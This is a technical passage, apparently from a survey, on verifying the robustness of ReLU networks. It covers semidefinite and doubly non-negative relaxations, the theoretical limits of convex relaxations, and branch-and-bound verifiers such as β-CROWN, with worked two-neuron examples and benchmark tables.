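The dual again moves constraints into the objective, but now some of them are quadratic. In the two-neuron network, give both ReLU equations the multiplier c, and give the input constraints the multipliers (c + 1)/2 and c/2. The Lagrangian is

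```
y1 + y2 + c·(y1·a − y1²) + c·(y2·b − y2²)
        + (c + 1)/2·(1 − x1²) + c/2·(1 − x2²)
```

All the variables are ordinary numbers again, and they have no limits. For positive c, the best y1 is (1 + c·a)/(2c), and y2 has the same form. Substituting these values cancels x2 and leaves x1 − x1²/2 plus a constant, which is largest at x1 = 1. The bound is

```
D(c) = 1 + c + 1/(2c)
```

Its minimum is 1 + √2, at c = 1/√2. Any c from 1/2 to 1 proves the limit of 2.5, so the verifier doesn't need to find the minimum. The quadratic multiplier functions described earlier gave the same best value.

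If c is zero or negative, the Lagrangian has no maximum. A quadratic function of unconstrained variables has a maximum only if it does not curve upwards in any direction, which means its matrix has no positive eigenvalue. So the eigenvalue condition on P in the relaxation becomes an eigenvalue condition on the multipliers in the dual. Enforcing this condition exactly after every step would take too long in a large network.

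Dathathri and colleagues replace the condition with a penalty. They rescale the N inputs and activations so that each lies between −1 and 1. With v = (1, x), the Lagrangian for multipliers λ is then k(λ) + ½·vᵀM(λ)v, for some number k and matrix M. Each constraint v_i² ≤ 1 also gets a multiplier κ_i ≥ 0. If the matrix diag(κ) − M, where diag(κ) has the κ_i on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, has no negative eigenvalue, then

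```
vᵀMv  ≤  sum of κ_i·v_i²  ≤  sum of κ_i
```

and k + ½·(sum of κ_i) is a valid bound. If the smallest eigenvalue is −s instead, adding s to every κ_i raises all the eigenvalues by s and restores the condition. The bound becomes

```
k(λ) + ½·(sum of κ_i) + ½·(N + 1)·s
s = max(0, −smallest eigenvalue of diag(κ) − M(λ))
```

The penalty, the last term of the bound, makes the bound valid for any non-negative λ and κ. The best bound still equals the optimum of the semidefinite relaxation.

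The new dual function s is convex. The smallest eigenvalue of diag(κ) − M is the minimum of wᵀ(diag(κ) − M)w over all unit vectors w, and for each w this expression is affine in the multipliers. So s is a maximum of affine functions, like the dual functions described earlier. It can have a kink where the two smallest eigenvalues are equal. An eigenvector for the smallest eigenvalue gives a subgradient.

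Dathathri and colleagues find this eigenvector with the Lanczos algorithm, which requires only matrix-vector products. Each product takes about as much computation as a forward and backward pass through the network, and the program never has to store the matrix. For a network with 10,000 activations, a general-purpose solver would need about 10 petabytes of memory.

Lanczos can overestimate the smallest eigenvalue, which would make the penalty too small and the bound invalid. The final bound therefore uses an exact eigenvalue routine, which takes five minutes on a large convolutional network, compared with 0.2 seconds for a Lanczos step.

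They tested mainly on networks trained without regard to verification. The table gives shares of 500 test images.

| Network | Activations | Epsilon | Attack failed | Semidefinite dual | Triangle linear program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | about 1,000 | 0.1 | 93.4% | 91.0% | 26.6% |
| MNIST, A-Adv | about 10,000 | 0.1 | 95.2% | 87.8% | 0.4% |
| CIFAR-10, A-Mix | about 10,000 | 2/255 | 53.0% | 39.6% | 5.8% |
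| CIFAR-10, B-Adv | about 20,000 | 2/255 | 64.0% | 32.8% | 2.2% |

The first network is the four-layer one from Raghunathan and colleagues, who had certified 82 percent. The two relaxations have the same optimum when they use the same ranges, so the improvement to 91 percent comes from computing better ranges with CROWN instead of interval arithmetic.

The results are worse on the larger networks, and in preliminary experiments the shortfall kept growing with network size. Each convolutional instance could take up to three hours on a graphics processor. BICCOS later proved about half of the images robust, in under 20 seconds each, on what appear to be the same two CIFAR-10 networks. For small changes to each pixel, a fast, loose bound combined with case splitting therefore now works better than this tighter bound.

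The semidefinite dual can also handle quadratic properties. Dathathri and colleagues verified the decoder of an image generator, where the property limits the squared distance between the output and the original image. They certified half of the test images for changes about 50 times as large as interval arithmetic could.

### SDP-CROWN

*SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a semidefinite bound inside the backward pass instead of solving one large semidefinite program. It is designed for 2-norm perturbations, which are changes of limited Euclidean length, so the input region is a ball.

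At each layer, the backward pass replaces g·ReLU(z) with a linear function ν·z plus some slack. The usual slack comes from the chords, so it has to be valid over the whole box of ranges. SDP-CROWN keeps the slopes ν but computes slack that only has to be valid over a ball with centre ẑ and radius ρ. For every z in the ball and every t > 0,

```
g · ReLU(z)  ≤  ν · z  +  ½·( t·(ρ² − |ẑ|²) + |φ|²/t )
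φ_i  =  max( 0,  ν_i − t·ẑ_i,  g_i − ν_i + t·ẑ_i )
```

This method also gives a dual bound. Moving the constraint |z − ẑ|² ≤ ρ² into the objective with multiplier t/2 leaves a separate problem for each neuron, and φ_i comes from solving that problem. The method therefore adds only one parameter per layer, which gradient descent can optimise together with the slopes. A full semidefinite relaxation would have about n² parameters for a layer of n neurons.

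In the two-neuron network, (a, b) lies in a ball of radius 2 around the origin. Both neurons have g = 1 and ν = 1/2, so φ = (1/2, 1/2), and the best t gives a slack of 2·|φ| = √2, compared with 2 from the chords. The linear part adds 1, as before, so the bound falls from 3 to 1 + √2. SDP-CROWN reaches the full semidefinite bound here in one backward pass.

If the input region is a disc of radius 1 instead of a square, the true maximum is still 2, but (a, b) now lies in a ball of radius √2. The slack is 1, and the bound of 2 is exact. The ordinary backward pass gives 1 + √2 for the disc.

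Chiu and colleagues prove a general version for a single ReLU layer and a ball centred at the origin. In this setting, the usual slack is ρ times the sum of the φ_i, and the new slack is ρ times the square root of the sum of their squares. The new slack is up to √n times smaller and is the smallest valid slack for the given slopes. The theorem doesn't cover other centres or deeper networks, although the new slack was also smaller in tests on those.

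The verifiers were compared on 200 images per network. The "Lipschitz" column gives results for a simple baseline that multiplies the largest factors by which the layers can each stretch a vector.

| Network | Neurons | Attack failed | SDP-CROWN | BICCOS | Lipschitz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 994 | 54% | 32.5% (2.5 s) | 38% (198 s) | 29% |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 48,858 | 84% | 79.5% (88 s) | 0% (304 s) | 77% |
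| CIFAR-10, CNN-B | 15,876 | 59.5% | 49.5% (16 s) | 3% (302 s) | 33% |
| CIFAR-10, large convolutional | 65,546 | 72.5% | 63.5% (73 s) | 6% (282 s) | 47.5% |

The first row shows what the simplification loses, because a full semidefinite relaxation verified 53 percent of images on that network. The full relaxation took about 18 minutes per image and was too slow for the other networks.

The large advantage over BICCOS depends partly on the networks. Chiu and colleagues retrained all of them so that no layer stretches distances much, which is why even the simple baseline does better than branch and bound on the three larger ones. SDP-CROWN also uses the amount each layer can stretch distances to compute the radius of each ball, so on networks trained in other ways the balls can become too large to help.

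A weight matrix can turn a ball into a long, thin, tilted ellipsoid, and enclosing this in a ball or an upright ellipsoid adds much empty space. The affine-image version of SDP-CROWN (Chiu et al., 2026) keeps the tilted shape and adjusts the slopes to it. Doing this exactly would require ensuring that a dense matrix has no negative eigenvalues. The method instead uses a stricter condition that guarantees this and is easier to check. After rescaling, each diagonal entry must be at least as large as the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. Combined with branch and bound, the method improved verified accuracy by 27% to 63.5% over earlier methods on five networks without the special training.

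### An exact convex formulation

Brown and colleagues asked what would make the semidefinite relaxation exact. They write each pre-activation value as z = p − n, where p and n are non-negative and p·n = 0, so p is the neuron's output and n is the part that the ReLU removes. The matrix contains the products of all these variables and must be completely positive, meaning that it is a sum of matrices v·vᵀ where each vector v has only non-negative entries.

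Each v in the sum, after rescaling, is a candidate for the network's behaviour, and the matrix holds weighted averages over the candidates. Brown and colleagues impose every linear equation in both its original and squared forms. Together, these fix the average of an expression and the average of its square, so the expression cannot vary across candidates and every candidate satisfies the equation. The average of p·n is zero and no candidate has a negative p or n, so p·n is zero for each candidate. Every candidate is therefore a behaviour the network can produce, and the optimum is exact.

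This problem is convex but still hard to solve. In this formulation, all the difficulty of verification comes from requiring the matrix to be completely positive, and even testing whether a given matrix meets that condition is NP-hard.

The doubly non-negative relaxation replaces complete positivity with two conditions that a solver can handle: the matrix has no negative eigenvalues and no negative entries. For matrices of up to four rows, these conditions are equivalent to complete positivity. For larger matrices, they also allow candidate vectors with negative entries, because the negative products can cancel in the average that forms the matrix.

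In the two-neuron network, the semidefinite optimum violates the second condition. The product of the removed parts, y1 − a and y2 − b, is (1 − √2)/2, or about −0.21, although neither part can be negative in a real network. That optimum is unique, so the doubly non-negative bound is below 1 + √2.

Brown and colleagues tested the relaxations on 100 random networks with two inputs, ten hidden neurons and one output. The doubly non-negative relaxation was often exact, while the relaxation of Raghunathan and colleagues never was. Allowing negative entries in the matrix gave relative errors of at least 243, and leaving out the squared network equations gave relative errors of at least 63.

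### Finding a certificate when the multipliers are not unique

The doubly non-negative relaxation has a constraint for every entry of a large matrix, so standard solvers soon run out of memory. Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026), in *(DNN)²*, write the matrix as Y·Yᵀ, where Y has only two columns. Such a product never has a negative eigenvalue, and the number of variables grows in proportion to the number of neurons instead of its square. But the problem is no longer convex, so a solver may stop at a local optimum. In the convention used here, the value at that optimum could be below the relaxation's maximum, so it does not prove anything until the verifier shows that the optimum is global.

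The verifier combines the objective matrix with the constraint matrices, each weighted by its multiplier, to form a certificate matrix S. If the multipliers satisfy the usual optimality conditions at Y and S has no negative eigenvalue, then Y·Yᵀ is a global optimum of the relaxation.

For the ordinary semidefinite relaxation, the multipliers at a solution are usually unique, so checking one set is enough. They are unique when the gradients of all the active constraints (those that hold with equality) are linearly independent. In the doubly non-negative relaxation, many entries of the matrix are zero, and each adds an active constraint. The gradients are then dependent, and many different sets of multipliers satisfy the optimality conditions. The solver returns one of these sets, and the S computed from it may have a negative eigenvalue even if another set would give a valid certificate.

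Zhang and colleagues therefore search for the valid multipliers that maximize the smallest eigenvalue of S. This problem is convex and non-smooth, like the dual of Dathathri and colleagues. The solution is globally optimal if this maximum is zero or more and, under a mild condition, is not optimal if it is negative. Because solvers satisfy the optimality conditions only approximately, the search allows small errors in them.

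On 100 random networks of the kind Brown and colleagues used, the method matched the exact answer 95 percent of the time. Across other widths and depths, it found the relaxation's global optimum in 84 to 100 percent of cases. The relaxation was exact in all but two instances, so most of the remaining failures were local optima. The certificate search never accepted a false optimum, but in 0.075 percent of cases it timed out on a solution that matched the exact answer.

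These networks are tiny, and none was trained on data. Zhang and colleagues compared running times on an artificial network with k hidden layers of k neurons and a single fixed input. The direct solver ran out of memory at k = 11, or 121 hidden neurons, while the running time of the two-column version grew much more slowly. But the comparison excludes the certificate search, which currently requires solving a semidefinite program as large as the original relaxation. Any multipliers that give a valid S would work, so the search could stop early, but they leave a faster version to future work.

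## What convex relaxations cannot prove, however tight

Even with unlimited time and exact computation of every convex hull it needs, a convex relaxation cannot prove every true property unless its constraints span the full depth of the network. This limit is separate from NP-hardness, which constrains verifiers that must finish quickly. Interval arithmetic fails on a function that rises and then falls, and the triangle relaxation fails on the maximum of two inputs. Relaxing whole layers jointly removes both failures, but its error can still be arbitrarily large on some networks.

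### Intervals and three points on a line

Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, consider a classifier with one input and three data points. The points −2 and 2 have a negative label, and 0 has a positive one. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so the most one can ask is that the label stays the same at every distance below 1 from each point. The network

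```
f(x) = 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = 1 − |x|
```

has this property. But for inputs in [−ε, ε], interval arithmetic lets both ReLUs equal ε at once, so its lower bound is 1 − 2ε instead of 1 − ε. It can prove that the output is positive only for ε below 1/2.

Other networks do better, but Mirman and colleagues prove that no ReLU network, whatever its size or shape, allows interval arithmetic to prove robustness at every distance below 1 from these points. A network that is robust at all these distances must output 0 at both −1 and 1, because it is continuous and changes sign there. Their main theorem is that if a ReLU network gives several inputs the same output, then some box strictly inside the smallest box around those inputs has interval bounds that include that output. The theorem therefore gives an interval strictly inside (−1, 1) whose output bounds include 0, so interval arithmetic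 cannot prove that the output is positive there.

In the network 1 − |x|, for example, the hidden neurons output (1, 0) at input 1 and (0, 1) at input −1, and both pairs sum to 1. The centre of the box around them, (1/2, 1/2), also sums to 1, and interval arithmetic allows this pair whenever the input range contains [−1/2, 1/2].

The limit is stricter for networks with one hidden layer. Suppose data points lie 2 apart on a line with alternating labels, and the network must output exactly 1 or −1 at each. With at least ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 points (9 for α = 1/2, 25 for α = 0.1), interval arithmetic cannot prove any such network robust within distance α of every point. Yet for any number of these points, some network with one hidden layer is robust at every distance below 1. The published version, *The Fundamental Limits of Neural Networks for Interval Certified Robustness* (2022), calls this a paradox.

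The theorem about three points rules out exact bounds but allows close ones. Vechev, Mirman and Baader had already proved in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* that, for every continuous function and every error tolerance, some network approximates the function within that tolerance and has interval bounds within that tolerance of the function's true range. So some network allows an interval proof for the three points at distance 0.99. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2020) extends the result to other activation functions.

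Being unable to reach a distance of exactly 1 cannot account for a gap as large as the one on CIFAR-10, where certified accuracy had stalled at about 60 percent while ordinary accuracy was above 95 percent. Mirman and colleagues suggest that their theorem explains this gap, but a likelier explanation is that networks with tight interval bounds are hard to find, or much larger than the ones people train.

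The theorem also depends on the activation function. If neurons computed absolute values instead of ReLUs, 1 − |x| would need only one neuron and its interval bounds would be exact. But in preliminary experiments, Mirman and colleagues found such networks no easier to train or verify.

### The maximum of two inputs

The triangle relaxation is exact for 1 − |x| on [−ε, ε]. Its chords give ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) ≤ (x + ε)/2 + (−x + ε)/2 = ε, so the lower bound on 1 − |x| is 1 − ε, which is the true minimum.

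*Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* examines more generally which functions can be computed by a ReLU network for which a given relaxation finds the exact minimum and maximum on every box of inputs. The table shows the answers for piecewise linear functions of one input. "Yes" means a suitable network exists for every function of that kind, and "open" means the question was unresolved when the paper appeared in 2024.

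| Relaxation | Monotone functions | Convex functions | All functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | yes | no | no |
| DeepPoly, slope always 0 or always 1 | yes | yes | open |
| Triangles | yes | yes | open |
| All neurons of a layer jointly | yes | yes | yes |

Interval arithmetic can handle monotone functions because nested ReLUs can clip a range at both ends. The network β − ReLU(β − ReLU(x)) outputs 0 for negative x, x itself between 0 and β, and β beyond that. Interval arithmetic is exact for this network because the inner ReLU raises values below 0 to 0 and the outer one caps values at β. Sums of scaled and shifted steps like this one give every monotone piecewise linear function.

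With two inputs, triangles already fail on the maximum, which needs only one ReLU. On the square where both inputs are between 0 and 1, the relaxation gives

```
max(x1, x2)  =  x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2)
             ≤  x2 + (x1 − x2 + 1)/2  =  (x1 + x2 + 1)/2  ≤  3/2
```

although the true maximum is 1. This is surprising because the function never decreases in either input, so evaluating it at the corner (1, 1) gives the exact answer.

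Using a different network for the same function would not help. The proof uses a point on the diagonal x1 = x2 and a box around it so small that every neuron is either stable or switches exactly on the diagonal. Within that box, the neurons can be merged layer by layer, without loosening the triangle bounds, until the network has the form b + w1·x1 + w2·x2 + α·ReLU(x1 − x2). The only network of this form that computes the maximum is the one above, and on a box of width δ its upper bound is too high by δ/2. The error shrinks with the box but never reaches zero, which is consistent with the theorem that bounds can be arbitrarily close to exact.

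Taking the convex hull of the neuron's output jointly with its two inputs fixes this example. The constraints defining the hull include ReLU(x1 − x2) ≤ 1 − x2, which gives the exact bound of 1.

### Relaxing a whole layer jointly

Even relaxing all the neurons of a layer together, using the exact convex hull of the layer's inputs and outputs, does not give exact bounds for every feedforward ReLU network. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2026) proves this, and its proofs have a formal version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The paper's earlier version, *Multi-Neuron Unleashes Expressivity of ReLU Networks under Convex Relaxation* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024), claimed the opposite. Its proof relied on a false lemma that a ReLU layer turns any convex polytope (a bounded region with flat sides) into another convex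 polytope.

Mao and colleagues illustrate the failure with inputs in the square [−1, 1]², and a variant of the two-neuron network does the same. Keep a = x1 + x2 and y1 = ReLU(a), but let the second neuron be y2 = ReLU(−a). The next layers compute

```
output = |y1 − 1| + |y2 − 1|
```

where each absolute value is a sum of two ReLUs. The task is to find the smallest output. This mirrors the maximisation used elsewhere, because minimising an output is the same as maximising its negative. To prove that the output is at least 0.5, for instance, the verifier maximises the violation 0.5 − output, so a lower bound on the output becomes an upper bound on the violation.

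At least one of y1 and y2 is always 0, so the pairs the network can produce form an L from (2, 0) to (0, 0) to (0, 2). Each coordinate that is 0 adds 1 to the output, so the output is never below 1, and it equals 1 at (1, 0).

The L is not convex. Its convex hull is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), which contains (1, 1), the midpoint of the two tips. The output at (1, 1) would be 0, so the relaxation's minimum is at most 0, while the true minimum is 1. The violation of the property above is at most −0.5, but the relaxation's bound on it is at least 0.5.

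No other constraint in the relaxation removes the false point. The hull also includes a, but the triples (a, y1, y2) = (2, 2, 0) and (−2, 0, 2) average to (0, 1, 1), and a = 0 is a legitimate value. Constraints from later layers cannot remove the point either, because to be sound they must allow every point that the earlier layers' constraints allow, including this one.

In the original two-neuron network, the possible pairs (y1, y2) fill the triangle y1 + y2 ≤ 2, which is convex, so taking the convex hull adds no points. Mao and colleagues prove more generally that the layer-by-layer relaxation gives exact bounds if the set of values the network can produce is convex after every layer.

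Their Theorem 3.3 covers the opposite case. For any input polytope with more than one point, and any T > 0, there is a network whose lower bound is at least T below the true minimum, and another whose upper bound is at least T above the true maximum. A single input x between −1 and 1 is enough. The hidden neurons ReLU(x + 1) and ReLU(x) trace a path from (0, 0) through (1, 0) to (2, 1). The hull of this path contains (1, 1/2), and the remaining layers compute

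```
2T·|y1 − 1| + 2T·|y2 − 1/2|
```

which is at least T everywhere on the path but 0 at the false point.

Relative error matters more than absolute error, because scaling up a network's output can make any nonzero absolute error arbitrarily large. If the last layers in the example with the L are replaced by y1 − ReLU(y1 − y2), which is the smaller of y1 and y2, the true output is 0 for every input, but the relaxation's upper bound is at least 1. Mao and colleagues prove that the range between the relaxation's lower and upper bounds can be any number of times as wide as the true range.

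### Relaxations that span several layers

In the example, a relaxation that covered all the layers at once would account for the fact that (1, 1) never occurs. Suppose a relaxation computes the exact convex hull of every group of r consecutive layers, counting matrix multiplication and ReLU as separate layers. If r is the full depth, this is the convex hull of the whole network, so its bounds are exact.

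Theorem 4.2 shows that a relaxation that spans only a fixed fraction of the layers is not enough in general. For every fraction α below 1 and every T > 0, there is a network of some depth L for which a relaxation spanning αL layers (rounded down, but at least one) gives a bound that differs from the exact value by at least T. The theorem holds for both lower and upper bounds.

The proof takes the earlier network and inserts identity layers, which pass their inputs on unchanged, between the part that produces the non-convex set and the part that exploits it. The two parts have 2 and 3 layers. The construction makes the total depth equal to the larger of 1/α and (2 + 3 + 1)/(1 − α), rounded up:

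| Fraction spanned | Total layers | Identity layers | Layers spanned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 | 7 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 60 | 55 | 54 |
| 0.99 | 600 | 595 | 594 |

No group of layers is long enough to span the identity layers between the first part and the second. Therefore, no group contains both the layers that produce the values and the layers that use them. The identity layers carry the false point from the first part to the second.

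A verifier could defeat this construction by deleting identity layers before it starts, but Mao and colleagues have another for activation functions such as sigmoid and tanh. This one relies on tanh(−c), 0 and tanh(c) being equally spaced. A false point halfway between two real ones therefore stays halfway between them after the activation, and rescaling then returns all three to where they started. Other values change, so deleting these layers would change the function. The result for relaxations of one layer at a time is broader and holds for every continuous activation function that is not a polynomial.

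### What the theorems cover

Theorem 3.3 applies to k-ReLU and PRIMA, whose constraints are looser than a layer's exact hull. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* claims that joint relaxations bypass the convex barrier, which is true only of the barrier for relaxing one neuron at a time.

By contrast, GCP-CROWN can use cuts that combine neurons from any layers. Mao and colleagues class it as a looser version of the full-depth relaxation, so neither theorem limits it. However, finding enough cuts to make its bound exact can be hard.

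The theorems rule out exactness for relaxations whose constraints each involve only part of the network's depth. The abstract of the revised paper calls this result "a universal convex barrier", which is too broad because the full-depth hull is convex and exact. The completely positive program of Brown and colleagues is also convex and exact, and they show that removing any of its constraints would misrepresent the network.

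The theorems also don't show how often the problem arises. Each one relies on a network constructed to defeat a relaxation chosen in advance, so it gives no information about networks trained for other purposes. The large gaps measured on trained networks are for the triangle relaxation, and they would shrink by an unknown amount if the verifier used whole-layer hulls. In the 2024 version of their paper, Mao and colleagues noted that nobody had an algorithm for such relaxations, so there is no experiment to settle the question.

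### Putting the answer into the network

For any network f and input polytope, there is another network that computes the same function on that polytope and that the layer-by-layer relaxation bounds exactly. Mao and colleagues prove this by adding a final step that clips the output. If m and n are the true minimum and maximum of f, the new network computes

```
m + ReLU(f − m) − ReLU(f − n)
```

For any value of f, the difference between the two ReLUs is between 0 and n − m. These bounds are linear inequalities, so they still hold on the convex hull of the two neurons, and the relaxed output stays between m and n. The final bounds are exact no matter how loose the bounds on f are.

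This does not help verify an existing network, because the construction needs m and n, which verification is meant to find. If a guessed range were too narrow, clipping would change the function, and the resulting bounds would not apply to the original network.

The revised paper's abstract lists this as something that relaxations of single neurons cannot achieve. That depends on what one asks for. The impossibility result for the maximum function requires one network to be exact on every box, whereas here the network only has to be exact on a single polytope chosen in advance. For that, even interval arithmetic is enough if the ReLUs are nested:

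```
n − ReLU( n − m − ReLU(f − m) )
```

In the two-neuron network, m = 0, n = 2, and interval arithmetic bounds y1 + y2 between 0 and 4. The inner ReLU leaves this range unchanged, and subtracting it from 2 gives [−2, 2]. The outer ReLU then gives [0, 2], and the final output also lies in [0, 2]. This bound is exact, but only because the network already contains the constant 2.

### Splitting the input into convex pieces

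A verifier can restore exactness without being given the answer by dividing the input region into convex polytopes on which the set of possible values stays convex after each layer. The relaxation is then exact on each polytope, so the smallest lower bound and the largest upper bound across the polytopes are exact for the whole region.

In the L example, two pieces are enough, the inputs with x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and those with x1 + x2 ≤ 0. On each piece, the pairs (y1, y2) form one arm of the L. Each arm is a straight segment, so neither hull contains the point (1, 1). The lower bound is 1 on both pieces.

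Relaxing whole layers jointly can need far fewer pieces than relaxing single neurons. One example is a network that finds the maximum of d inputs between 0 and 1 by comparing the first two, then comparing the larger of them with the third, and so on. The set of possible values stays convex throughout, so the joint relaxation needs only one piece. With single-neuron relaxations, splitting on the first comparison leaves two subproblems, each a maximum of d − 1 inputs that needs splitting again, so exact bounds take 2^(d−1) pieces, or 524,288 for 20 inputs.

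Mao and colleagues also prove that, for every ReLU network, the joint relaxation never needs more pieces than a single-neuron one. Both counts assume the worst order in which a search could split the neurons. The theorem assumes that the single-neuron search keeps splitting until every neuron is stable. By then the network is linear on each piece and the joint relaxation is exact, so a search using the joint relaxation can always stop at least as early.

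In practice, a single-neuron search stops as soon as its bound proves the property, often while many neurons are still unstable. Using fewer pieces also doesn't necessarily shorten the running time, because computing the hull of a whole layer can take exponential time on every piece. Dividing the region well is also difficult, and Mao and colleagues leave an efficient algorithm for it to future work.

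## Splitting into cases until the bound is tight enough

Branch and bound makes up for a loose relaxation by applying it to smaller and smaller cases. Whenever the bound for a case is too high, the verifier picks an unstable neuron and splits the case in two, one with the neuron on and one with it off. The neuron is linear in each half, so it no longer needs the triangle relaxation. On the two-neuron network, the triangle relaxation gives a bound of 3 when applied once, but with three cases it proves the limit of 2.5.

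### The procedure

The verifier keeps a list of open cases, which at first contains only the whole input region. It then repeats four steps:

1. Take a case from the list and compute an upper bound on the violation within it.
2. If the bound is at most zero, drop the case, because the property holds there.
3. Otherwise, run the real network on the input where the relaxation reached its maximum. If the violation there is positive, stop, because the property is false.
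4. If not, choose a neuron that is still unstable and add two new cases to the list, one with z ≥ 0 and one with z ≤ 0.

If the list runs out, the property holds, because the cases together cover the whole region.

With the triangle linear program as the bound, this procedure is complete for ReLU networks. Each split fixes one more neuron, so after at most n splits in a row a case has no unstable neurons left. The network is then linear within that case, so the linear program is exact. If its bound is still positive, the input that attains it is a real counterexample, and step 3 ends the search. The linear program also detects cases that contain no inputs. There are at most 2^n fully split cases.

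The argument fails for curved activation functions such as sigmoid, which never become linear however often the verifier splits. Wang and colleagues note that branch and bound still works on such networks, but completeness is hard to guarantee. A verifier can split an input's range instead of a neuron's. This suits the aircraft networks, which have five inputs, but not image classifiers with thousands.

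### The search tree of the example

For the two-neuron network and the limit of 2.5, the search has five steps:

| Case | Triangle bound on y1 + y2 | Reached at (x1, x2) | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole region | 3 | (1, 0) | split on a |
| a ≤ 0 | 2 | (1, −1) | none, limit proved |
| a ≥ 0 | 3 | (1, 1) | split on b |
| a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 0 | 2 | (1, 0) | none, limit proved |
| a ≥ 0 and b ≤ 0 | 2 | (1, 1) | none, limit proved |

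When a ≤ 0, the first neuron outputs 0 and the second outputs at most b/2 + 1 ≤ 2. When a ≥ 0, the first neuron outputs exactly a, but the relaxation still reaches 3 at (1, 1), so the bound doesn't improve. All the slack at that point comes from the second neuron, so only splitting on b removes it.

The number of cases can grow exponentially even when each gap is easy to close. Suppose we add the outputs of k copies of this network, each with its own two inputs. The true maximum is 2k, and the verifier has to prove an upper bound of 2k + 0.5. One copy takes three final cases, and the search has to combine each of them with every case of the other copies, which makes 3^k cases. With 20 copies, or 40 neurons, that is about 3.5 billion. Verifying the copies separately would take 60 cases, and adding the joint inequality for each copy's pair of neurons would make splitting unnecessary.

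### Split conditions as multipliers

A linear program can include a condition such as b ≥ 0 as one more constraint. The backward pass described earlier is much faster, but its last step maximises over the whole input box, including inputs that violate the condition. The pass can still treat the split neuron as linear, but doing so without enforcing the condition can make the bound worse.

Take the objective y1 − y2, whose exact maximum is 2. Before any split, the backward pass replaces y1 by its chord and y2 by the line with slope 0, which gives a/2 + 1 ≤ 2. In the case b ≥ 0, the second neuron is on, so y2 = b and the bound becomes

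```
a/2 + 1 − b  =  1 − x1/2 + 3·x2/2  ≤  3
```

The maximum is at (−1, 1), where b is −2. This input does not belong to the case at all.

The method of Wang and colleagues, β-CROWN, moves the split condition into the objective. If the case requires z ≥ 0, the verifier adds β·z for some β ≥ 0. The added term is never negative within the case, so the result is still an upper bound. If the case requires z ≤ 0, the verifier subtracts β·z. In the backward recursion, only the coefficients of the split neurons change:

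```
ν = g + β      if the case requires z ≥ 0
ν = −β         if the case requires z ≤ 0
```

Split neurons have no chord and add no slack. In the example, b has g = −1, so its coefficient becomes β − 1 and the bound is

```
1 + |β − 1/2| + |3/2 − β|
```

This equals 2, the exact answer, for every β from 1/2 to 3/2.

Gradient descent adjusts the β values together with the slopes. Every case now needs the same computation with different numbers, which suits a graphics processor. The verifier takes a batch of cases from the list, splits each one, bounds all the halves together and returns the unproved ones to the list. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) describes verifiers that process thousands of cases in parallel this way. A linear-programming solver would slow them down because it usually runs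 on ordinary processors.

### When the bound equals the linear program's

The earlier result about optimal slopes also holds for split cases. Wang and colleagues prove that if the hidden ranges are fixed and both the slopes and the β values are optimal, the bound equals the optimum of the triangle linear program with the split conditions as constraints. The bound is usually somewhat looser than this optimum after only a few steps of gradient descent. As with slope optimisation, it can be tighter than this optimum if the verifier recomputes the hidden ranges separately for each case.

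Once the verifier has split every unstable neuron, no slopes are left to choose and the hidden ranges no longer affect the bound. The bound is then a convex function of the β values alone, and descent with suitable step sizes converges to the exact maximum for that case. The method is therefore complete without a linear-program solver.

The multipliers are also needed to recognise empty cases. Suppose the two-neuron network has a third neuron that receives y1 + y2 − 2.5, as in an earlier example. The case with all three neurons on requires 2·x1 ≥ 2.5, which no input satisfies. With the multiplier β on this condition, the bound on y1 + y2 is

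```
maximum of  2·x1 + β·(2·x1 − 2.5)   =   2 − β/2
```

The bound falls without limit as β grows, which can only happen if the case is empty. Without the multiplier, the bound would stay at 2. An earlier verifier by Xu and colleagues lacked these multipliers and needed a linear program to rule out empty cases.

### Many loose bounds against a few tight ones

On the CIFAR-10 "base" network from the earlier comparisons, a verifier that solved a linear program for each case examined about 1,000 cases per property in an average of 2,368 seconds and timed out on 36 percent of the properties. With the same rule for choosing splits, β-CROWN examined about 510,000 cases in 226 seconds and timed out on 6 percent. β-CROWN examined about 5,000 times as many cases per second, partly because it ran on a graphics processor.

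In 2021 the main alternative was a much tighter semidefinite bound with no splitting. Wang and colleagues compared β-CROWN with the semidefinite method of Dathathri and colleagues on seven networks, stopping β-CROWN's search early if it had not finished. On the MNIST network, β-CROWN proved 70.5 percent of images robust and the semidefinite method 43.4 percent. On the six CIFAR-10 networks, β-CROWN was ahead by 2 to 14 percentage points. β-CROWN took 6 to 50 seconds per image, while the semidefinite method took more than 20 hours.

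The semidefinite percentages came from the original paper, which used a larger sample of images, so the smaller differences are not reliable. But Wang and colleagues also compared the bounds directly on 100 images for each of two networks, and β-CROWN's was tighter every time. All these tests allowed small changes to each pixel, whereas SDP-CROWN was designed for changes of limited Euclidean length.

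### Choosing the neuron to split

The choice of neuron to split matters because a good split can settle many cases at once instead of merely doubling the work. The simplest rule picks the neuron with the widest range. The common BaBSR rule quickly estimates how much each split would improve the bound and picks the neuron with the highest estimate. Filtered smart branching takes BaBSR's best few candidates, runs a backward pass for the two halves that each would produce, and keeps the split that improves the bound most.

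Looking ahead cut β-CROWN's average number of cases on the base network from about 510,000 to 208,000, and its time from 226 seconds to 118. On the deep network, the number of cases fell from 205 to 41, but the time fell only from 6.1 seconds to 5.7, because a graphics processor can handle a few hundred cases at once.

Li and colleagues choose which neuron to split by looking at the input where the bound failed. In their example, two neurons affect the output equally, and the first has the range [−2, 18] and the second [−4, 4]. At the failing input, the first neuron has the value 8 and the second has the value 0. The first neuron's chord is then too high by 1 and the second's by 2, so splitting the second removes twice as much error at that input. A rule based on width would split the first instead.

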